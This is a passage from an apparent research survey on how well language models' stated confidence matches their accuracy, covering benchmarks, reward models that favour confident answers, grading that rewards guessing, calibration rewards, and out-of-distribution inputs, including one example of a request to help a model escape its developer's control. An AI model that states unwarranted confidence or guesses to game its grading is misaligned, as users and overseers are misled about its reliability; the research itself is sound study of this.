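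Overconfidence is harder to use as a check on training because it also depends on how many questions the model gets right. Suppose a model states 85% confidence in every answer and gets 75% of a test right. If its developers then teach it more facts and it gets 90% right, it goes from overconfident to slightly underconfident without any change in how it reports its confidence. Choosing easier questions could have the same effect. To find out whether training made a model more candid, it would be better to compare answers of similar difficulty before and after training, or to check whether confidence falls when the questions get harder.

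Regression to the mean does not fully explain the nine-point gap either. Michael and colleagues add that a fallible reasoner lacks some relevant facts without knowing it, so it has no reason to lower its confidence. They also suggest that people's preference for confident answers may have shaped the models' training.

### Fifteen models and a random guesser

More recent models appear in ConfidenceBench, a test described by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, which the first author wrote without help from a language model and has kept private so that they don't end up in training data. There are 50 of each of four kinds:

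- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table
- calculations in which one rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer
- exact words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of chapter seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*
- "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026

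Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right more often than Claude Opus 4.6, but the two tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367.

For comparison, someone who picks one of the four options at random and says "25%" every time would be right a quarter of the time and score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models scored worse than this, even though they answered 55% to 69% of the questions correctly.

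The random guesser is an odd standard because it gets a fairly low Brier score just by being usually wrong and stating low confidence. Model A, which states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, is just as well calibrated but scores 0.24. A more informative baseline for each model is the score it would have got by stating its own overall accuracy every time. For a model with accuracy p, that score is p(1 − p), shown in the last column.

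| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this standard, Claude Opus 4.6's confidence reports were more useful than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, because much of Gemini's good score came from answering more questions correctly. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored clearly worse than they would have by giving the same confidence every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same. Flash-Lite's stated confidence was nearly always either close to 25% or above 80%, and its high-confidence answers were often wrong.

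The human tester was one volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Two models had better Brier scores than this person, but the difference of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between the models' own runs. This is weak evidence that models now judge their confidence better than people do.

On the unknowable questions, the models mostly stated 25% confidence, which seems right for a question that nobody could answer from memory, but the better models chose the correct option far more than 25% of the time. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count this as underconfidence and prefer it to overconfidence. Another reading is that the questions were not quite unknowable, because some colours are more common for kiosks than others and a model could guess well without having seen this one. On either reading, the models seem to have recognised the type of question and given the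 standard modest answer instead of estimating how good their guess was. A developer who saw only these 25% replies could easily mistake this habit for good judgement.

More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 on its low reasoning setting to 0.117 on standard, but its score of 0.121 on high is too close to the standard score to separate them. Larger models also tended to do better than smaller ones of the same generation. Newer models were not always better, since Flash-Lite is more recent than several models that beat it easily.

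These results cover models up to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Developers have released stronger models since, and Flash-Lite's results are a good reason not to assume that calibration has improved along with capability. ConfidenceBench and LifeEval also use short questions with definite answers. Neither tests whether a model can predict if it will successfully complete several hours of programming.

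### How much depends on the asking

Earlier studies disagreed about whether a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities better indicate whether its answer is correct. Kim and Kang suspected that some of the disagreement came from how confidence was measured. They tested five small open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four question sets, for 20 combinations in total. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and the correctness grade fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured the answer's token probabilities.

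The score for a whole answer was the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For example, an answer with two tokens of probability 0.9 and 0.4 scores the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. The average score was 0.15 when the answer followed a bare question, and 0.73 when the same answer followed the instruction that had originally produced it, which asked for a short guess and a probability. This is likely because a model wouldn't normally reply to a bare question with one or two words, so those words get a low probability there even when the model is fully confident of the fact.

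The comparison between stated confidence and the token score changed just as much. After the bare question, stated confidence was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.70 against 0.57 for the token score. After the original instruction, the token score's average rose to 0.76, higher than that of stated confidence. The change of context clearly reversed which measure ranked answers better in eight of the 20 combinations. Claims that models are more honest in words than in probabilities, or the reverse, therefore mean little unless researchers specify the exact text the model was given.

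The stated confidence was fixed in the results so far, but in another experiment Kim and Kang supplied the answer and let the model write only the probability. Many trivia answers have several accepted spellings. Replacing the first listed spelling with the dataset's standard form raised stated confidence by 11 points on average, although both were correct. The standard form was also much closer to what the models would write. A correct answer got only about 6 points more than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 22% of such pairs it got less.

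On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer a confidence rating 4 points higher than another model's wrong answer, without being told which was its own. Kim and Kang think the model may simply be agreeing with its existing beliefs. These results suggest that stated confidence partly measures how natural an answer looks to the model. This is often a reasonable clue because familiar answers are often right, but it fails when a model has learned something false.

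Rewording the request for confidence also changes the confidence a model states. Xia and colleagues tried seven versions of the request, which moved GPT-4o's confidence in one answer from 5% to 95%. To measure the average effect, they took the standard deviation of each answer's confidences across the seven versions, on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged about 0.10 over nine models from 2024 and 2025. For GPT-4o it was about 0.06, so the extreme case was far from typical. For OLMo-7B, the smallest model, it was 0.25, close to the 0.27 that random numbers would have given. Rewording only the request for the answer had a much smaller effect, about 0.03.

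Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence varied little when models expressed the same answer in slightly different words, with a standard deviation of less than 0.01. They compared answers that a model had produced itself, which were mostly alike. Kim and Kang may have found a larger effect, 11 points for spelling, because they supplied forms that the model would rarely have chosen.

The steadiness was also a weakness, because stated confidence barely moved even when the meaning of the answer changed. On Xia and colleagues' measure of sensitivity to different answers, it averaged 0.065, below the 0.091 for random numbers. P(True), in which the model labels an answer true or false, reached 0.229. A model's stated confidence may therefore depend largely on the question and little on the particular answer.

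On open questions, six of the same nine models had worse Brier scores for their stated confidence than random numbers would have had. On average, the models scored 0.382 and the random numbers 0.337. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.26, compared with 0.05 on the multiple-choice science trivia used by Michael and colleagues. The two studies also differ in their questions and prompts, so the gap can't all be attributed to the format. But a list of options makes questions easier and gives a model something to compare its answer with, and chatbot users don't usually supply one.

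### Calibrated without being good at finding errors

In the largest comparison, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on a difficult multiple-choice exam with subjects from physics to law. They found that accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. For example, GPT-4.1 was accurate but poorly calibrated, while the less accurate Qwen3-235B-A22B was better calibrated. They also warn that a well-calibrated model does not necessarily give its wrong answers lower confidence than its correct ones.

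Kim and Kang's averages show how this can happen.

| | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score after a bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |

The token score was better calibrated than stated confidence but worse at ranking answers. It was generally too low and stated confidence was too high, and the second error happened to be larger. A developer who chose between them by ECE would pick the token score, which is only slightly better than chance at finding mistakes. Rescaling afterwards could remove much of stated confidence's ECE, as it did for Model B, but it would not correct the order in which the token score ranks answers.

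Tao and colleagues also compared three ways of measuring uncertainty: token probabilities, a number stated by the model, and the hedging phrases in its reply, which a second model converted into a score. The phrases gave the best calibration and ranking. This result is compatible with Liu and Cohan's finding that the same phrase can stand for different levels of confidence in different datasets, because Tao and colleagues used a single exam and had the second model judge the whole reply instead of looking up a fixed value for each phrase.

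The method also had a flaw that made some small models look good. These models often ignored the instructions or gave no indication of their confidence, and the second model tended to score such replies as very uncertain. Many of those replies were wrong, so the scores ranked the answers well. The ranking was good because the second model detected bad replies, not because the small models reported anything useful about themselves.

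On average across the study, reasoning models were much better calibrated than the others and slightly better at ranking. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones did better up to a point. Tao and colleagues found that reports were more reliable on subjects such as maths than on law or history. Results on Michael and colleagues' logic puzzles were terrible even though these also call for reasoning, but the models that could solve the puzzles were reasonably calibrated on them. How good a model is at a kind of question probably matters more than whether the question calls for reasoning or for facts.

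Even the better ranking in the table, with an AUROC of 0.70, misses many errors. It is good enough for deciding which answers to check first, but the confident answers still need checking.

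## How training changes what a model says about its confidence

Part of a model's overconfidence comes from the training that makes it useful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints two plots from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. In reinforcement learning, developers reward some outputs and adjust the weights to make similar outputs more likely. Each plot compares the probability GPT-4 gave an answer with how often that answer was right, on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. The two matched well before reinforcement learning and much less well afterwards. The plots are now old, and they show token probabilities, so we can't tell from them what GPT-4 would have said if asked how sure it was.

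Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities because its penalty is a proper scoring rule, which means that the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is right. For each token, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer 90% on a group of two-option questions, but that answer is right only 70% of the time. Its average penalty is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1, or 0.76. If it gave 70% instead, the penalty would fall to 0.61. Training adjusts the weights to lower the penalty, so a simple mismatch like this one doesn't last.

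A calibrated model can still make things up. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. Later training could teach the model to say it is unsure, but whether it does depends on what developers reward.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and a version trained on demonstrations were both better calibrated than a third, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Pretraining and training on demonstrations both use the logarithmic penalty, but DPO only raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, so it no longer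 keeps the probabilities in line with the facts. This comparison also concerns the probabilities a model gives to answers with different meanings, not the confidence it states.

### Reward models that favour confidence

In the older and more common form of preference training, developers first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then adjust the language model, often with an algorithm called PPO, so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

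Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models prefer confident answers regardless of quality. They took a standard set of answer pairs, each with a better and a worse answer, and added random confidence scores, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When both answers were identical, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even if the answer was bad. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the scores.

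A language model can therefore earn more reward by sounding sure, without learning anything about when it is right. Leng and colleagues also compared two open models before and after preference training. The earlier versions gave a range of confidence scores on a set of common-sense questions, while the later ones mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

Their measurements of calibration are less clear. Leng and colleagues write that standard PPO made calibration worse, but for Llama3-8B, one of their two models, it lowered ECE in nine of 12 comparisons. Some of this drop came from better accuracy. On school maths problems that the model worked through step by step, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If nearly all the error was overconfidence, the model's average stated confidence was about 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after it, so ECE fell because the model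 got more answers right, not because it stated lower confidence.

Changes in accuracy don't fully explain changes in calibration, though. Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, also used PPO on versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B that had not had preference training. Averaged over two question sets, ECE rose from 0.27 to 0.31 for Llama and fell from 0.27 to 0.18 for Mistral, with almost no change in either model's accuracy. Preference training evidently doesn't always harm calibration. A bias in the reward model pushes models towards high confidence, but the size of the effect seems to depend on other details of the training.

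Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on the answers people chose and low confidence on the ones they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone, removes the stated confidence before scoring the answer, and then adjusts the score:

reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (c − 0.5)

Here r is the reward model's score for the answer without its confidence, and c is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the stated confidence is 90% and loses 0.8 if it is 10%.

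Both repairs generally lowered ECE. But the adjustment is linear in c, so a model does best by saying 100% whenever it expects an above-average score and 0% whenever it doesn't, even when the honest answer is 60%. The reward model's score also only estimates what people like, and people may like a wrong answer.

One of the best-looking results was nearly useless for finding errors. With the further-trained reward model, Mistral-7B's ECE on a set of science questions fell from 0.10 to 0.01, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.55 to 0.51, barely above chance. The model got 89% of the questions right, so it could have gotten almost the same scores by giving 89% as its confidence every time, as Model A does. Li and colleagues found less benefit from this repair, which left Llama's average ECE at 0.27, the same as before any PPO.

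### Writing like an expert

Reward models may not be the only cause. The online essay *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone preferring confidence.

Pretraining text is full of facts that the model doesn't yet know. If a physics professor writes that a certain method is standard in her field, treating this as true helps the model predict the rest of her article. Developers then train the model to produce high-quality answers, which in effect means writing as an ideal expert would. When such a model invents a detail about dimicillin, it builds on that detail as if a reliable author had written it. Experts rarely stop mid-article to say that they have confused themselves, so the model rarely does so either.

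According to the essay, someone who writes a demonstration of a correct answer only has to know the answer, but to demonstrate "I don't know" at the right moments, they also have to know what the model knows. This is difficult in practice, and one possible remedy is to train the model again on its own answers, encouraging caution wherever those answers were wrong or inconsistent.

The essay argues this without an experiment. The argument fits a result cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). After instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good replies), models are significantly more confident in an answer that appears as their own output than in the same answer from a user. The argument fits less well with the Mistral comparison, where the model trained only on demonstrations stayed fairly well calibrated, although that study measured probabilities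 instead of statements. The explanation may also apply less to reasoning models. A reader of the essay pointed to a case where OpenAI's o1 began to state a fact, recognised that it had not worked it out yet, and went back to do so.

### No marks for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models guess because of the way researchers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so even a one-in-365 guess at someone's birthday raises the expected score. When Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

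Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains made-up claims. They argue that special tests for made-up answers won't help much if a model that always guesses keeps getting the best scores on all the others.

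They propose writing a confidence threshold t into each question's instructions. A correct answer still earns 1 point and declining earns 0, but a mistake now loses t/(1 − t) points. Under the earlier rule for declining, answering with a penalty of λ is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). Here λ is t/(1 − t) and 1 + λ is 1/(1 − t), so the cut-off is t.

| Threshold t | Cost of a mistake | Average score for answering when 80% sure | Best choice |
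|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | Decline |

Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3. Ordinary grading is the case t = 0, where guessing always improves the expected score.

A developer could test a model without asking it for a percentage by checking, at each of these thresholds, which questions it answers and how many it gets right. Kalai and colleagues call good performance across all thresholds behavioural calibration. Testing this way avoids awkward replies, such as the model saying it is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

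Announcing the threshold probably isn't enough. In the experiment described earlier, with penalties from 0.1 to 100, models kept answering almost every question however high the penalty. The rule would have to apply in training as well as testing.

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under ordinary grading, but they don't measure how much test scores shape any developer's training. They acknowledge that preference training has reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They claim that further progress will be harder as long as the best-known tests reward guessing.

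### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

When developers train a model to reason, they often use this kind of grading as the reward. A program checks the final answer to a maths problem, and the model gets 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution, and the model's stated confidence has no effect.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured what this does to a small pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They also tested the model on six other sets of questions, from trivia to graduate-level science. The last row of the table shows the results for their fix, which also rewards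 accurate confidence.

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets | AUROC on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Correctness-only training made the model more confident on all the datasets, although ECE improved on HotpotQA and worsened elsewhere. After training, the model got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37, which are exactly the scores of a model that says "100%" every time. On the other sets, all three figures were 0.46. Similar arithmetic puts the model's average stated confidence before training at about 93%. ECE fell on HotpotQA only because accuracy there rose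 by 23 points.

The same thing may have happened in a study whose abstract and results appear to conflict. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same seven tasks. They measured confidence from the token probabilities of answer labels, or of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. They write in the abstract that reinforcement learning and DPO made confidence less reliable. But in their results, reinforcement learning lowered ECE from 0.163 to 0.135 and barely changed AUROC, from 0.806 to 0.809. They attribute the lower ECE to a 2.4-point rise in accuracy. DPO also lowered ECE, to 0.117, but AUROC dropped to 0.785.

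These figures are weak evidence against a simple rule that reinforcement learning ruins calibration. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning before Xie and colleagues started, so much of any damage may already have been there. Training on correct examples had a far larger effect, lowering ECE to 0.034 and raising AUROC to 0.879.

That improvement made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues let the model do so whenever its confidence in an answer was below a chosen threshold. Before the extra training, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that led to a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because the model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. After the training, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

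*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports results consistent with those of Damani and colleagues. Small models rewarded only for correctness became overconfident, while those whose reward included a Brier-type score were well calibrated. The one exception was a model that often failed to reply in a valid format.

Comparisons of finished models seem to show the opposite. Reasoning models had much lower ECE than chat models on the life-expectancy questions and were also better calibrated in the comparison of 80 models. However, these studies compare different models rather than one model before and after a single kind of training. The reasoning models' developers may also have trained them on confidence, and working through a problem at length may help a model detect its own uncertainty. Damani and colleagues cite contrary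 evidence, including AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline questions they can't answer. The studies suggest that a correctness-only reward does not encourage accurate reports of confidence, and that its effect on calibration depends on the starting model and the rest of its training.

### Paying for an honest report

To repair this, Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from the correctness reward. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

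reward = y − (q − y)²

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The first term averages p. The Brier penalty averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as for any report q. The expected reward is therefore

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence q equal to p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 when the model reports 60% confidence and 0.20 when it reports 100%.

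The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers and stating 0% confidence in them. An answer given with an honest 60% confidence would incur an average penalty of 0.24. With both terms, the deliberately wrong answer earns 0 and the honest attempt earns an average of 0.36.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes giving a model further training after DPO to bring its probabilities into line with its accuracy. In one case, its calibration error fell from 0.195 to 0.024. Training with only the calibration part of the objective brought the error to nearly zero, but accuracy fell to 25% because the model was close to guessing at random.

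Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score here. With the logarithmic score, the expected reward for an honest report is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer, which earns 0, would score higher than an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct. The same is true for any answer with less than about a 65% chance. Giving more weight to correctness lowers this threshold, but the problem remains for very unlikely answers because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

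This trap may matter less in practice than in theory. When Li and colleagues tested an existing training method that uses a logarithmic score, accuracy fell by a point or less. The method lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.27 to 0.10 for Llama and to 0.15 for Mistral.

In Damani and colleagues' experiments on HotpotQA, the combined reward lowered accuracy by about one point compared with correctness-only training, but it cut ECE to 0.03 and raised AUROC to 0.69. The model's Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.235 it would have received by stating its overall accuracy every time. So the model had learned to tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones, though far from all. Some of that skill could come from noticing that a paragraph was missing, which is a real reason for doubt but unusually easy to spot.

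Li and colleagues used a different target, for which they had the model answer each question ten times. They measured how often it was right, then adjusted this figure according to how scattered the wrong answers were. When all ten answers are wrong, the target confidence is 25% if they are identical and zero if they are all different. A model that has firmly learned something false is therefore trained to report more confidence than one that is guessing. This moves the target some way from calibration towards faithfulness, the match between the confidence a model states and its own uncertainty. Average ECE fell to about 0.08 for both of their models.

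### Teaching confidence by example

Developers can also train a model to imitate examples of well-judged confidence. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 on arithmetic questions, with confidence targets based on how often it got each kind of question right. The model remained moderately calibrated on kinds of arithmetic not in its training, which was early evidence that a model could learn more than a fixed list of confidence levels.

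A more recent method, ConfTuner (2025), doesn't need a target percentage for each example. Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes it as fine-tuning with a Brier-style objective, which only requires knowing whether each answer was right.

Cacioli's own experiment shows how teaching by example can go wrong. He used Gemma 3 4B, a small model. On a set of trivia questions, it gave nearly the highest possible confidence to 97.7% of its answers but answered only 57% of the questions correctly. He had the model answer each of 2,000 training questions ten times, then set a confidence target for each question based on the number of correct answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He published his plan in advance, including a rule for when to stop.

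Cacioli's plan also excluded questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, because he didn't want to train it on wrong answers. The model had been right all ten times on most of the remaining 1,107 questions, so nearly all the remaining targets were 95%, and the training taught the model to say 95%. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 points. Under the plan, these results meant stopping.

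Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, an unplanned step he presents as exploratory. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. The model now stated 5% confidence for 494 of the 1,000 answers, of which 22% were right, and 95% for 498, of which 77% were right. It had learned to sort its answers into two groups instead of stating graded probabilities, and its stated confidence was still off by about 17 or 18 points in each group.

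To check that the model hadn't merely learned a new format, Cacioli trained another copy with the same targets shuffled among the questions. Its AUROC was 0.501, about chance, so the original model's result depended on the link between confidence and correctness in its training examples.

The repair lowered accuracy on trivia from 57.2% to 49.7%. The filtered version had lost slightly more, so the wrong answers in the training set were probably not the main cause. On a multiple-choice exam that was not part of the training, accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, but this is hard to interpret because the model also began to answer in a different format. Training meant only to change a model's confidence can evidently change its answers a lot too.

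### Old habits of confidence

Reinforcement learning has a related weakness, because it can only reward confidence levels that a model states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked at three recent small models before any training on confidence. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and most wrong answers also came with one of a few high values.

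For each confidence value, the pressure to say it more or less often is

(how often the model says it) × (its expected reward − the model's average reward)

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model gives its confidence as 95% in 99 of 100 replies and as 60% in the other one. The average Brier penalty is 0.24 for answering 60% and 0.36 for answering 95%. But because the model so rarely answers 60%, the pressure towards that answer is only 0.0012. If the model gave each value half the time, the pressure would be 0.031, about 25 times as strong.

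Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward. ECE improved but AUROC did not, because the model mostly switched between a few confidence values. When they moved from an easier set of maths problems to a harder one, the model's accuracy fell by 39.1% but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%. AUROC had risen when Damani and colleagues used the same reward. They started from a pretrained model, whereas Wang and colleagues started from one that already had habits from post-training, which may explain the difference.

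Their remedy is to train the model by example before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 60%, so each right answer gets a target of 80% and each wrong one 30%. The targets average 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, which matches the success rate, and they also teach the model to separate right answers from wrong ones.

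This alone would still leave 61% of the targets at exactly 0% or 100%, because the model solved many questions every time or never. Wang and colleagues therefore draw equal numbers of examples for each target value. They keep the wrong answers, as Cacioli did in his second attempt, but use them to train only the confidence, not the reasoning. They report better calibration and discrimination, with similar accuracy, for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried across 16 sets of questions.

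### What a trained report is evidence of

These repairs make it harder to use stated confidence to check whether training made a model candid. If developers reward accurate reports directly, accurate reports show that the reward worked, but they may be weak evidence about the rest of the model's behaviour.

Suppose a model with general candour would pass a confidence test 90% of the time, and a model without it would pass 30% of the time. A developer who is 50% sure that a model has general candour should be 75% sure after it passes. Now suppose the developer has trained both models on confidence reports, so that the one without general candour passes 80% of the time. A pass should now raise the developer's estimate only from 50% to 53%. These numbers are made up, but any training aimed at the test will weaken it in this way. The same problem arises when developers train models to admit misbehaviour.

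Training can change a model's stated confidence largely independently of its accuracy. The two models that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA had nearly the same accuracy, yet one stated 100% confidence every time and the other was almost perfectly calibrated. ReDoubt, one of the five methods that Wang and colleagues tested, deliberately trains accuracy and stated confidence separately. It first trains a model on correctness, then freezes that part of the training and tunes only the stated confidence. This is a sensible way to protect accuracy, but if a model's reports improve after such tuning, that isn't evidence that its reasoning became more careful, because the tuning didn't change the reasoning.

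A developer can check for memorisation by testing the model on kinds of task that were not part of the confidence training. A model that had only memorised which HotpotQA questions deserve low confidence would do badly on graduate-level science. The model trained by Damani and colleagues ranked its answers about as well on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the six other sets. Its ECE worsened from 0.03 to 0.21, but was still far below the pretrained model's 0.40. The model seems to have learned something general about which answers to doubt, while the right level of confidence depended more on the task.

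Transfer was weaker in Cacioli's experiment, where AUROC fell from 0.774 on new trivia questions to 0.616 on the multiple-choice exam, still above the original model's 0.535. He also warns that when a model learns to give more informative reports, its underlying ability to judge itself may not have changed.

Success on new tasks is therefore evidence mostly of skill at reporting confidence. In all of these experiments, the new tasks were still questions with checkable answers, and the researchers asked for a confidence level. A model could do well by learning which questions are hard in general, and it might still make up an answer when a user asks about dimicillin without mentioning confidence. A stricter test would change how the model has to express its confidence as well as the subject. For example, a developer could train a model to give percentages on maths problems, then check whether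 it hedges appropriately in ordinary answers about medicines or asks for help during a long task.

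## What it means for an input to be unlike the training data

Before anyone can check a model's statement that an input is unfamiliar, they have to decide what to compare the input with.

A model's training distribution is the range and frequency of inputs that its developers trained it on. An input is out-of-distribution if inputs of its kind were absent or very rare in that distribution. The definition has to refer to kinds of input because the exact wording of almost every long input is new. A customer's complaint about a delayed flight probably never appeared in training word for word, but thousands of similar complaints did.

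### Unlike which data?

Each stage of training has its own data, which can differ a lot from the data used in other stages. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language models on new material, treats pretraining data, later training data and test data as separate distributions. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the data behind OLMo 2, an open model. The model's pretraining text includes web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopedia articles, while its last stage uses demonstrations, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems with checkable solutions.

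An operator, meaning a company that builds a product on a model, adds another standard by writing instructions such as "help customers book flights". Nobody trained the model on this scope, but the operator may still want the model to flag requests outside it. The table gives plausible entries for an airline's booking assistant.

| Input | Pretraining text | Later training | Operator's scope |
|---|---|---|---|
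| A page of *Moby-Dick* with no request | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Outside |
| A request for a meal voucher | Familiar | Familiar | Outside |
| A booking code in a format introduced last week | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Inside |
| A request to help the model escape its developer's control | Familiar from fiction | Probably rare | Outside |

For most of these inputs, a model could correctly answer either yes or no to "Is this like your training data?", so it is better to specify the comparison in the question.

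The last row matters most for safety. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an online essay, warns against training a model as a chatbot and hoping that its good behaviour will carry over to far larger decisions. The essay also argues that being out of distribution is a matter of degree and direction, which a yes-or-no flag would not capture. Suppose a program learns to recognise forks from examples with three to five tines. A new fork of a similar design is only slightly unfamiliar. A six-tined fork is ordinary in material and shape but new in the one respect that matters, its number of tines. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below is new in several respects.

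### New style and new content

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide an input's features into background features, which don't affect the correct answer, and semantic features, which do. If a program trained to judge film reviews receives book reviews, the background shifts. "Book" replaces "movie", but "best" and "beautifully" still indicate praise. If a flight-booking assistant receives a request for a meal voucher, the shift is semantic, because the request belongs to a category the assistant never learned.

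They compared two ways of detecting unfamiliar texts. One used the confidence of a classifier, a program that labels texts, for example as "positive" or "negative". The other trained a small language model on the familiar texts and measured how well it predicted each new text. AUROC here is the chance that a method scores a random unfamiliar text as stranger than a random familiar one.

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Shift | AUROC, predictability | AUROC, classifier confidence |
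|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Background | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | Semantic | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Four kinds of encyclopedia entry | Ten other kinds | Semantic | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Predictability won in 11 of 12 background shifts and lost in both semantic ones. The reason is visible in the classifier's calculation. If style is independent of the label, then

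P(label | text) ∝ P(content | label) × P(style) × P(label)

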